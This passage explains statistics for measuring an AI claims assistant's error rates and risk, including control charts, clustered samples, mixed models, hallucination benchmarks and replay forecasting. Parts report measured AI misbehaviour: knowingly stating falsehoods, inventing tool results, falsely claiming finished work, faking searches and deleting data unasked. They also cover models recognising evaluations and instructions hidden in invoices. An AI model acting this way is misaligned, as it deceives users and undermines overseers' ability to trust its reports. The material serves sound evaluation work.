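With 400 records in each period, the insurer has only about a 12% chance of detecting the rise to 4%. The fault rate would have to reach about 7.4% for the chance of detection to be 80%. At this sample size, a report that "the fault rate has not changed significantly" is almost useless unless it also gives the smallest change the review could have detected.

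Comparing two versions of the assistant needs fewer files when both process the same ones. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question, which removes much of the noise caused by some questions being harder than others. If the old version gets 3% of files wrong, the new one gets 4% wrong, and both get the same 2% wrong, the insurer needs about 2,350 shared files instead of 5,300 separate files for each version.

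The insurer can use the same method over time by running a fixed set of old files through the assistant every month. This will detect a change in the model or its instructions but not a change in the claims, such as a new form that the assistant misreads, so the insurer still needs fresh samples.

### Watching for drift

An insurer that tests its error rate every month will eventually get a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%, the same as for testing twelve metrics at once. Factories have dealt with this problem since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart proposed the control chart.

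NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* describes a control chart for proportions, called a p-chart. It plots the fault rate of each sample around a centre line, with limits three standard errors above and below. For samples of 400 and a usual rate of 3%, the limits are about 0.4% and 5.6%, so 23 faults in a month would be a reason to investigate. If the underlying rate has not changed, a false alarm comes about once in 370 samples, or once in 31 years of monthly samples.

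The drawback is that if the true rate rises to 4% and stays there, the chart will take about 18 months, on average, to signal. It is much better at catching a sudden jump to 6%, which has about a 60% chance of triggering a signal in the first month.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small lasting changes sooner by adding up the evidence. Each month the insurer takes the number of faults, subtracts the expected 12 and an allowance of 2 for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. It investigates if the total passes 14:

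| Month | Faults in 400 | Faults minus 14 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 17 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 16 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 19 | 5 | 17 |

No single month comes near the p-chart's limit of 23, but the total passes 14 in the sixth month. For a shift of one standard error, NIST's handbook gives an average delay of about 8 samples for a CUSUM and 44 for a Shewhart chart, at similar false alarm rates. An exponentially weighted moving average is another option for slow drift. It averages all the samples so far but gives older ones less weight.

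Adding rules makes a chart more sensitive but also causes more false alarms. With the Western Electric rules, a popular set, a chart also signals on patterns such as eight points in a row on the same side of the centre line. This raises the false alarm rate to about one in 92 points. An insurer with 20 weekly charts, one for each combination of fault and claim type, plots 1,040 points a year and should expect about 3 false alarms with the basic rule and 11 with the extra ones.

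Some combinations of rules do better. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to control charts, reports a simulation of 2,000 charts with 24 points each. Half of the charts contained a shift of two standard deviations. Two rules that look for unusual runs of points flagged 88.5% of the charts with a shift and 7.3% of those without. The guide recommends combining these rules with Shewhart's limits and using 20 to 30 points per chart, because the limits produce more false alarms on longer charts.

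All these charts need a reliable baseline. Shewhart's rule of thumb was at least 25 samples from a stable process, which would take the insurer about two years with monthly samples or six months with weekly ones. If it set the centre line from a single month, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.7% to 5.2%, so the limits could be badly misplaced.

A signal could mean that the provider updated the model, a new claim form arrived, or a stricter reviewer joined the team. The insurer can rerun its fixed set of old files to check for a model change, and have the new reviewer mark some old records to check for stricter marking.

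### When outputs are not independent

The formulas so far assume that faults in different records are independent. But faults can cluster across records as well as within one. If the assistant misreads the invoices of one repair firm, it will probably get most of that firm's claims wrong. Similarly, if a user sends a chatbot fifty similar questions, an error in one answer makes errors in the others more likely.

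Suppose the insurer saves effort by picking 40 repair firms at random and reviewing 10 records from each. If r is the correlation between faults in the same group and m is the number of records per group, the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The effective sample size is 400 if r is 0, about 143 if r is 0.2, and 40 if r is 1, because each firm then counts as a single record. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends the Wilson interval to such samples by replacing n with an adjusted size. With r at 0.2, this widens the insurer's interval from 1.7%–5.2% to 1.2%–7.3%.

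A simple random sample of the whole month avoids this problem when estimating that month's rate, because the outputs are drawn independently even if the faults occur in groups. Grouping still matters for predicting next month's rate. A storm, for example, could bring in hundreds of handwritten claims from one town. Such events make monthly rates vary more than the p-chart's formula allows, so the chart will give more false alarms.

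Grouping also matters when the unit being counted is smaller than the unit sampled. In the earlier review, the insurer randomly sampled 100 records, not the 800 individual statements they contained. If each summary had 8 statements, and the 8 false ones fell in 6 records, the correct standard error is about 1.2 times the simple one. If all 8 had fallen in one record, it would be 2.8 times the simple one, and the 800 statements would give no more precision than 100 independently sampled statements.

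Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. The test is therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. For RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%, so evaluators have to calculate the correction for each test.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, the correct confidence interval is twice as wide as the reported one. With few groups, even the usual correction for grouped outputs isn't enough. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were still too narrow in small samples, and they recommend Bayesian methods that model the groups directly.

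### More files or more runs?

An evaluation result varies for two reasons: a different set of files would have been easier or harder, and the same file can produce a different record on another run. Miller separates the two. If V is the variance between files, W is the average variance between runs on one file, and the evaluator runs each of n files K times, the variance of the average score is:

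(V + W/K) / n

Running each file more times reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs of the same file. The two assistants described earlier were each right 80% of the time. The first always failed on the same two files out of ten, so all of its variation was between files, and five runs leave its standard error at about 13 points, the same as one run. The second failed at random, so five runs cut its standard error from 13 points to 6.

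When reviewing takes most of the effort, it is better to review new files than repeated runs of the same files. For 400 reviews, the formula gives a variance of (V + W)/400 with 400 files run once, and (4V + W)/400 with 100 files run four times. The second variance is never smaller. Repeated runs make sense when suitable files are scarce or software does the marking.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove variation between runs, unless the system will really run that way. In one of his examples, a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, it gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. This replaces noise that extra runs could reduce with noise that only extra questions can reduce.

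### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

Suppose the assistant gets 188 of the insurer's 200 fixed test files right, or 94%. That figure can describe accuracy on those 200 files or estimate accuracy on all the similar files the insurer might receive. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026).

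Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can both be estimated at 94%, but the uncertainty differs. The files are fixed for benchmark accuracy and only the runs vary, so enough runs would make the interval as narrow as the insurer likes. Generalized accuracy has additional uncertainty from the choice of files, which more runs cannot remove. According to NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, evaluators often report one figure without specifying which accuracy they mean.

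The same choice arises with graders. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, calculated the reliability of ratings from three models. One reliability score was 0.93 if the three were taken to represent any capable model and 0.98 if the claim covered only those three, and both scores are legitimate.

Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard method in other fields. A simple version for the insurer would be:

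log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u

Here p is the chance that the assistant gets a particular file right, a reflects its general ability, and u reflects how easy that file is. The model treats each file's u as a random draw from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates the curve's width from the data. If a is 3.5, the assistant gets a typical file right 97% of the time. On a hard file with a u of −2, the chance falls to 82%.

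NIST tried the method on 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracies but different intervals. For generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of questions, the simple average of all questions had the widest intervals. Averaging several runs per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. For benchmark accuracy, which covers only the benchmark's own questions, the simple method's intervals were much wider than necessary. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a statistically significant lead on a leaderboard may not carry over to new questions.

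The statistical model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the task with word problems about small tables, results were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. On the task that asks whether arguments are logically valid, results varied more between runs on the same question. Extra runs would therefore make the estimate more precise mainly on the logic task, and extra questions mainly on the table task.

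The estimated difficulties can also help identify odd questions. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry was hardest for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' performance. An insurer might similarly find that the claims its staff consider complicated aren't the ones its assistant gets wrong.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The difficulties must roughly follow the assumed distribution, and runs on the same file must be independent given that file's difficulty. Models that compare several systems may need further assumptions. For example, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) assumes that each query is equally difficult for every system tested.

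NIST notes that the mixed model offers some ways to check its assumptions. The insurer would need to use them, because the difficulty of its files may not follow a bell curve. For example, if the assistant handles typed forms almost perfectly but fails on most handwritten ones, the difficulties form two clusters, and the model should at least include a separate term for handwriting.

Any estimate of generalized accuracy, including the simple average, also assumes that the test questions resemble a random sample from the wider population. Few benchmarks meet that condition, because their makers choose questions for difficulty or convenience. The insurer can come much closer by drawing its test files at random from a full year of claims. The estimate would still cover only claims like that year's, so a new type of policy would need new test files.

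## What do published hallucination rates say about errors in use?

Published hallucination rates help compare models tested under the same conditions, but they are poor estimates of how often a deployed system will be wrong. Figures published in 2026 for major companies' models range from 0.3% to nearly 60%, mainly because evaluators count different things.

### Results from late 2026

AA-Omniscience tests models on hard factual questions without letting them search. On version 1.1, released in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67), according to Artificial Analysis. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the questions wrong. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the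 number of questions a model didn't get right.

Here are the approximate results per 100 questions:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 65 or fewer |
| Wrong | 12 | 4 or fewer |
| Declined or partly right | 9 | 33 or more |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |

The limits for Gemini 4 follow from its 4% rate and its place in the net scores. Fable 5.2 took the top three places at different effort settings, the lowest with 64, so Gemini 4 scored no higher than that. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly, but when it doesn't have the answer it usually guesses, while Gemini 4 usually declines or gives a partial answer.

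TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash, whose model card dates from December 2025. The rate for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates its card to October 2026, ten months later. The drop mostly shows that the newer model declines to answer more often instead of guessing, rather than that it has far more knowledge.

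A low hallucination rate can mean little, since a program that always printed "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, as having the lowest rate on the previous version of the test, at 1%. By the formula, the other 99% of its failures were abstentions or partial answers. The best net score on that version was 44, so MiniCPM5-1B can't have got more than about 45% of the questions right, and it must have declined or half-answered at least 55%. The true share is probably much higher, because a model that small stores few obscure facts. If it got 5% right, it declined or half-answered 94%.

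The Claude results also probably combine answers from more than one model. The leaderboard labels them "Default Fallback", which probably refers to an arrangement that DeepLearning.AI describes in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic's software screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and either refused the prompts it flagged or sent them to a weaker model. Some of the wrong answers in Fable 5.2's score may therefore come from a different model. The score is still relevant to customers who use the same arrangement, because they get the same mixture.

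### Why the figures disagree

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test. OpenAI researchers had measured something much narrower in real ChatGPT conversations that March. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that GPT-5.4 presented information as true, despite indicating in its own reasoning that it wasn't, in 322 of every 100,000 responses. These figures measure different things:

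| Rate | Model | Counted as an error | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | Claude Fable 5.2 | A wrong answer to a hard question | Questions it didn't get right |
| 12% | Claude Fable 5.2 | A wrong answer to a hard question | All questions |
| 4.2% | GPT-6 Astra | An error on OpenAI's internal test | OpenAI has published few details |
| 0.32% | GPT-5.4 | A falsehood that the model's reasoning indicated was untrue | Responses in ordinary ChatGPT use |

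The last rate excludes honest mistakes, which are what most people mean by hallucinations. If the insurer's assistant gives a wrong date only because it misread the original, that error wouldn't count.

The choice of questions affects the hallucination rate at least as much as the definition does. Artificial Analysis keeps its questions difficult so that they separate the best models, whereas many ChatGPT conversations contain no obscure facts. Search also affects the rate, and probably explains part of the gap between GPT-5-thinking's 40% error rate on SimpleQA and its 4.5% on ordinary prompts with browsing.

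A model that declines questions less often than its predecessor can look better or worse, depending on the measure. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its accuracy and its rate of errors per question are both higher, and its net score is slightly lower. A company could truthfully advertise the higher accuracy and leave out the other two results.

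Graders also differ in what they check. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work run by Artificial Analysis, models produce documents such as memos. In the earlier version, a single language model graded each document against a list of criteria, so an invented fact might not have lowered the score if no criterion covered it. The current version uses three graders and checks every document against its sources. A document that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination now gets no credit.

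Another test on the Artificial Analysis site, MLCR-AA, is closer to the insurer's work than AA-Omniscience. It has models combine information from long, fragmented medical records, as staff do when they review insurance claims. It still can't replace a test on the insurer's own files.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. OpenAI removed identifying details from the conversations and had newer models answer them. The card reports how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user flagged. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning.

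OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, because they come from flagged conversations, which contain far more errors than average. The same is true of the insurer's flagged records.

Choosing conversations this way can also exaggerate the difference between two models. Suppose the insurer's old and new assistants each get 1,500 of the month's 50,000 files wrong, including 500 files that both get wrong. If the insurer builds a test from the old assistant's 1,500 errors, and each assistant gets the same files wrong again, the old one fails all 1,500 and the new one fails only 500. The new assistant appears to make a third as many errors, although both have the same overall error rate, because the test leaves out the files with its other 1,000 errors.

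OpenAI's comparison could have this bias if many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The card mentions only "prior models", so the size of any bias is unclear. A random sample of conversations would avoid it.

The two metrics are most useful together. If a new assistant's summary invents an electrician instead of a plumber, the first metric would detect the new error, but the second wouldn't because the old error is gone. Neither metric helps with errors that users never notice, such as the omission of the ten empty weeks.

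A test like this is therefore a good way to check whether a new version has fixed known failures. The insurer could keep every record that handlers correct and run those files through each new version before release.

### Scores that changed after publication

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that the model's published hallucination rate changed twice. It was 4.2% in the first copies on 3 September, 2% by early evening and 4.2% again by the following day. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra had 66% fewer errors than Sol on the first set of figures and 79% fewer on the second.

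OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That is a minor problem for a score of 80%, but a few points either way could halve or double a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items for the internal hallucination test. Readers therefore can't tell how precise the 4.2% is. The 95% interval would be 2.8% to 6.3% with 500 items and 3.8% to 4.6% with 10,000.

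The announcement also states that its scores are the highest the model achieved at any effort setting. An organisation that runs the model at a cheaper setting may get worse results than those published.

A mistake in running a test can remain in published results for weeks. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench because it had misconfigured the earlier run. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of answers in health conversations, which it grades against criteria written by doctors. OpenAI deserves credit for labelling the correction, but anyone who had already copied the scores into a risk assessment would have to notice it to update them. An organisation that relies on a published score should record when it read the score and check it again before making a decision.

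### Answer length

A longer answer can meet more of HealthBench's criteria without being more useful, so OpenAI adjusts scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Each extra 500 characters costs 2.99 points, and shorter answers gain at the same rate. The adjustment changes which model comes first:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
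| Average length (characters) | 2,313 | 2,285 | 1,764 | 1,760 |
| Score before adjustment | 58.4 | 58.7 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Score after adjustment | 56.5 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 58.3 |

The adjustment moves Astra from behind two older models to ahead of all of them. The adjusted ranking makes more sense if long answers waste readers' time, but it depends on a penalty that OpenAI chose.

By contrast, the share of responses with any error rises with length, because each extra claim could be wrong. If errors are rare and independent, a model can roughly halve that share by writing half as much, so the insurer should compare summary lengths before deciding that a new version is more accurate.

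### Saturated questions and leaked answers

A test is saturated when the best models do so well that it no longer separates them. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", beyond which differences in score mean little. The five models in the card have length-adjusted HealthBench scores between 55.8 and 58.3. They score between 51.8 and 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' work. The HealthBench scores show that the ceiling can be well below 100%, perhaps because doctors' criteria are sometimes debatable or graders apply them inconsistently.

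Artificial Analysis dealt with saturation by removing questions from AA-Omniscience, which affects its measures differently. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 10. If the evaluator removes 20 questions that the model got right, 80 remain:

| Measure | 100 questions | 80 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 62.5% |
| Net score | 50 | 37.5 |
| Errors per question | 20% | 25% |
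| Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience | 67% | 67% |

Three of the four measures get worse even though the model is the same. The hallucination rate stays the same because it excludes questions the model got right, so it is a little safer to compare across versions of the test than the net score. Claude's improvement is probably larger than the difference in net scores, because Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the old version and Fable 5.2 scored 67 on the harder one.

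A model's score can be too high if its training data included the test's questions and answers. This is called contamination. It differs from learning about coal coke from an encyclopedia, because a model that memorised a leaked answer key may be unable to answer any other questions about coal.

Artificial Analysis checks for contamination by comparing models' scores on its public and private questions. Models that had memorised the public questions would do better on them. Across 86 models, the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.991. This is good evidence against widespread contamination. One or two models could still have seen the answers without changing the average much, so the gap for an individual model is worth checking before relying on its score.

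The insurer's claim files are private, which makes contamination less likely. But its developers can produce a similar effect by rewriting the assistant's instructions until it passes the same 200 test files. Testing the assistant on files the developers have never seen would reveal this.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently in use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and had it classify each as a test or a real conversation. It correctly classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests. It also misclassified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. Most tests were recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

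A model may be able to recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. The researchers also checked how often a model's reasoning explicitly mentioned an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. This happened in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses to alignment tests and in none of the responses to ability tests. Tests of factual knowledge are more like ability tests, so there is little direct evidence that recognising such a test makes models invent fewer facts.

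Differences in instructions may matter more for hallucination rates than whether a model detects that it is being tested. AA-Omniscience's instructions encourage the model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, so a company whose instructions don't may see more guessing than the published rate suggests.

### Replaying past conversations

The most direct way to predict errors in use is to give a new model the work that an old one has already done. OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it had started doing this before releases. In the method Williams and colleagues describe, they take a random sample of real conversations, cut each one off after a particular user message, and have the new model write the next response. Another language model grades the responses for each kind of misbehaviour, and the resulting rates are the forecast.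 After release, the same grader marks a sample of the new model's real conversations.

The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the forecasts with the actual rates in March 2026. The table gives the rates per 100,000 responses for five kinds that involve false or misleading statements. The first column of numbers shows the actual rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2, which serve as a simple alternative forecast that nothing will change.

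| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true something its reasoning indicates is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misstates a tool's output or invents a result | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Claims to have finished work that it hasn't | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

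The replay's forecast for invented tool results was within 5% of the actual rate, even though that rate had more than tripled. The actual rate of known falsehoods was two and a half times the forecast, and the old model's rate would have been a much closer estimate. For the browser trick, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

The replay was a better predictor than the old model's rate in only 11 of the 20 categories, and on average it was no better. It did better on large changes, and was the better predictor in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Over three model releases, it predicted the direction of such changes correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where OpenAI also had a conventional test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, the replay was right about the direction of 12 out of 13 large changes, and the conventional test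 was right about 7.

Replaying conversations therefore gives good warning that something is about to get much worse, but is less good at predicting the exact rate. The warning is valuable even if the old rate is often the better forecast, because an organisation doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

The study has some weaknesses as a test of forecasting. The researchers registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, but later improved the method and filed new ones. No one on the team had looked at the results by then. They later found that they had copied the old model's rate for known falsehoods as 74 instead of 268, which had made their method look better. They corrected the mistake and reported the less favourable result. All of them worked for OpenAI, so it is reassuring that they published a forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21.

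#### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast can fail because users start asking different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. These were the requests users had actually made to that model, so any remaining error had to come from the replay. Replay error accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the replay software and the version serving real users, which they have since fixed.

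Tools are harder to reproduce. If a model tries to search the web or edit a file, the replay has to supply a result, and the original web page or file may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding tasks, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools, with access to the original conversation, past tool results and a copy of the code. A judge asked to pick the real transcript from each pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have that extra information, the judge chose the simulated transcript only 11.6% of the time.

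OpenAI ran a similar replay for GPT-6 Astra, using 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It ran both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on every task, so flaws in the replay should affect both models similarly. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. It flagged minor problems, which include overstating confidence and claiming success too readily, in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol.

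However, Astra may have been better at recognising the replay. Its reasoning showed signs of recognising an evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.8% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags, so recognition that appears in the reasoning doesn't explain the improvement. But a model could recognise a test without showing it in its reasoning. OpenAI published these figures as a signal about risk inside the company and cautions against treating them as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

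### What a replay can tell the insurer

Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from companies that connect their own software to the model. Their rates therefore don't transfer to the insurer, whose assistant reads files through such a connection.

Outsiders can run a rough version of the method with public data. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes WildChat useful to researchers without access to private data, but the insurer's own claim files are a better source for the insurer.

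Replaying a claim file is also much simpler than replaying a conversation, because the assistant reads a file and writes one record, with no user who might react differently to a new answer. The insurer can run a random sample of last month's files through the old and new versions, have people mark both sets of records without knowing which version wrote which, and write down the expected fault rate. After the release, it marks a fresh sample by the same rubric. If the forecast was 2% and the actual rate is 5%, either the claims have changed or the replay left something out. Running the new month's files through the old version would help to show which.

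The replay should use recent files. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. For a home insurer, a replay of July's claims could be a poor guide to errors in a January with many burst-pipe claims.

A replay can miss errors that occur only when the policy database fails. The digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents on simulated conversations before release, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes. The tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server set-up. But Nubank replaces any tool that could change a customer's account with an imitation that returns made-up answers in the right format, so the tests don't cover delays and faults in the real systems.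 If the insurer's imitation database always responds at once, the replay won't show whether the assistant writes "I checked the policy database" when the real one is down. The insurer can test for this by making the imitation fail on purpose in some runs.

Williams and colleagues note that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a replay of one million. A replay also contains only the kinds of work that people have already given the system. If the insurer lets its assistant approve small claims, replaying last month's files can show how accurate the records would be, but not how claimants will behave once they learn that software is deciding.

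## How do error rates become an estimate of risk?

To turn its fault rate into an estimate of risk, the insurer needs three more numbers: the share of faults that nobody catches, the chance that an uncaught fault does harm, and the cost of that harm. It has measured the fault rate carefully, but it will probably have to guess at least one of the others.

### From 1,500 faults to $60,000

The escape rate is the share of faulty outputs that pass every check and reach someone who acts on them. If handlers catch 60% of faulty records, the escape rate is 40%. The full calculation for a month is:

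| Step | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records produced | | 50,000 |
| Fault rate | 3% | 1,500 faulty records |
| Escape rate | 40% | 600 escaped faults |
| Chance that an escaped fault causes a wrong decision | 5% | 30 wrong decisions |
| Average cost of a wrong decision | $2,000 | $60,000 |

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, writes the same chain with three terms:

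expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm

The middle term is the insurer's escape rate multiplied by its chance of harm, 40% × 5% = 2%. The expected loss is then 3% × 2% × $2,000, or $1.20 per record. Each term needs its own evidence. A review of outputs measures the first term, but measuring the second requires tests that start with a failure and track what happens to it.

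The middle term also depends on how much the system is allowed to do alone, the subject of Srivastava's *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026). If the insurer let the assistant settle claims without a handler, the fault rate would still be 3%, but all 1,500 faults would escape and the expected loss would rise to $150,000.

Staff who write records by hand make mistakes too. If their records used to cause 20 wrong decisions a month, the assistant has added only 10, or $20,000. The chain also leaves out harm that doesn't start with a fault, such as a repair firm hiding instructions to the assistant in its invoices. Srivastava estimates losses from misuse separately.

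A probability also needs a time period. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a harm that looks improbable in a single interaction can be likely over a year. If one record in a million leads to a family wrongly losing its temporary housing, there is a 45% chance of at least one such case among the insurer's 600,000 records each year.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

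The insurer's review of 400 records put the fault rate between 1.7% and 5.2%, or about 17 to 52 wrong decisions a month. If the fault rate is 3% but handlers catch 30% of faults instead of the assumed 60%, there are also about 52 wrong decisions a month. An untested guess about how many faults handlers catch can therefore affect the estimate as much as the review's sampling error.

A catch rate of 60% may be optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published rates for medical text. In one study, doctors caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors. In another, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists averaged 61.8% on the easier task of finding missing words, with individual rates from 42% to 92%.

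Reviewers can notice an error without correcting it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors. Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food benefits, models detection and correction separately. Its AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so only 64% of the detectable errors get fixed. The insurer should count a planted fault as caught only if the handler changes the record or the decision.

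Suppose the insurer puts a rough 95% range on every term:

| Term | Best estimate | Range | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | 3% | 1.7% to 5.2% | 1.75 |
| Escape rate | 40% | 25% to 64% | 1.6 |
| Chance of a wrong decision | 5% | 2% to 12.5% | 2.5 |
| Cost | $2,000 | $1,000 to $4,000 | 2 |

Multiplying all the low ends gives about $4,000 a month, and multiplying all the high ends gives about $830,000. Both are unlikely, because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the combined factor F comes from adding the squares of the logarithms:

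(ln F)² = (ln 1.75)² + (ln 1.6)² + (ln 2.5)² + (ln 2)²

F is about 3.9, so the range is roughly $15,000 to $235,000. Knowing the exact fault rate would only reduce F to 3.5, while knowing the exact chance of a wrong decision would reduce it to 2.7. The insurer would therefore learn more by tracing a sample of escaped faults to the final decision than by reviewing thousands more records.

### When two checks miss the same faults

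Suppose the insurer adds an automated grader that misses 20% of faults. Handlers miss 40%, so it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that 8% of faults, or 120 a month, get past both. That is right only if the checks miss faults independently, and some faults are hard for both:

| Kind of fault | Number | Grader misses | Handlers miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented statements | 1,200 | 60 (5%) | 360 (30%) | 18 |
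| Omissions | 300 | 240 (80%) | 240 (80%) | 192 |
| All faults | 1,500 | 300 (20%) | 600 (40%) | 210 |

In this example, 210 faults escape instead of 120, even though the checks are independent within each kind of fault. If the insurer knew only the two overall miss rates, the share of faults that both checks miss could be anything from 0% to 20%, the smaller of the two rates. Srivastava recommends using the whole range unless someone has shown that the checks are independent.

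Omissions are a realistic choice for the hard faults. Fox and colleagues tested whether eight automated grader designs scored a flawed medical note below the same note without the flaw. The graders did so 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to 11 AI reviewers. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30. If the reviewers' misses were independent, multiplying their miss rates would give an expected total of about 0.02 errors missed by all 11. The actual total was seven, all of them omissions. Some of the reviewers were the same model with different settings, so their misses were likely to overlap a good deal. Pooling still helped, since the reviewers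 together caught 93 errors, 22 more than the best one alone.

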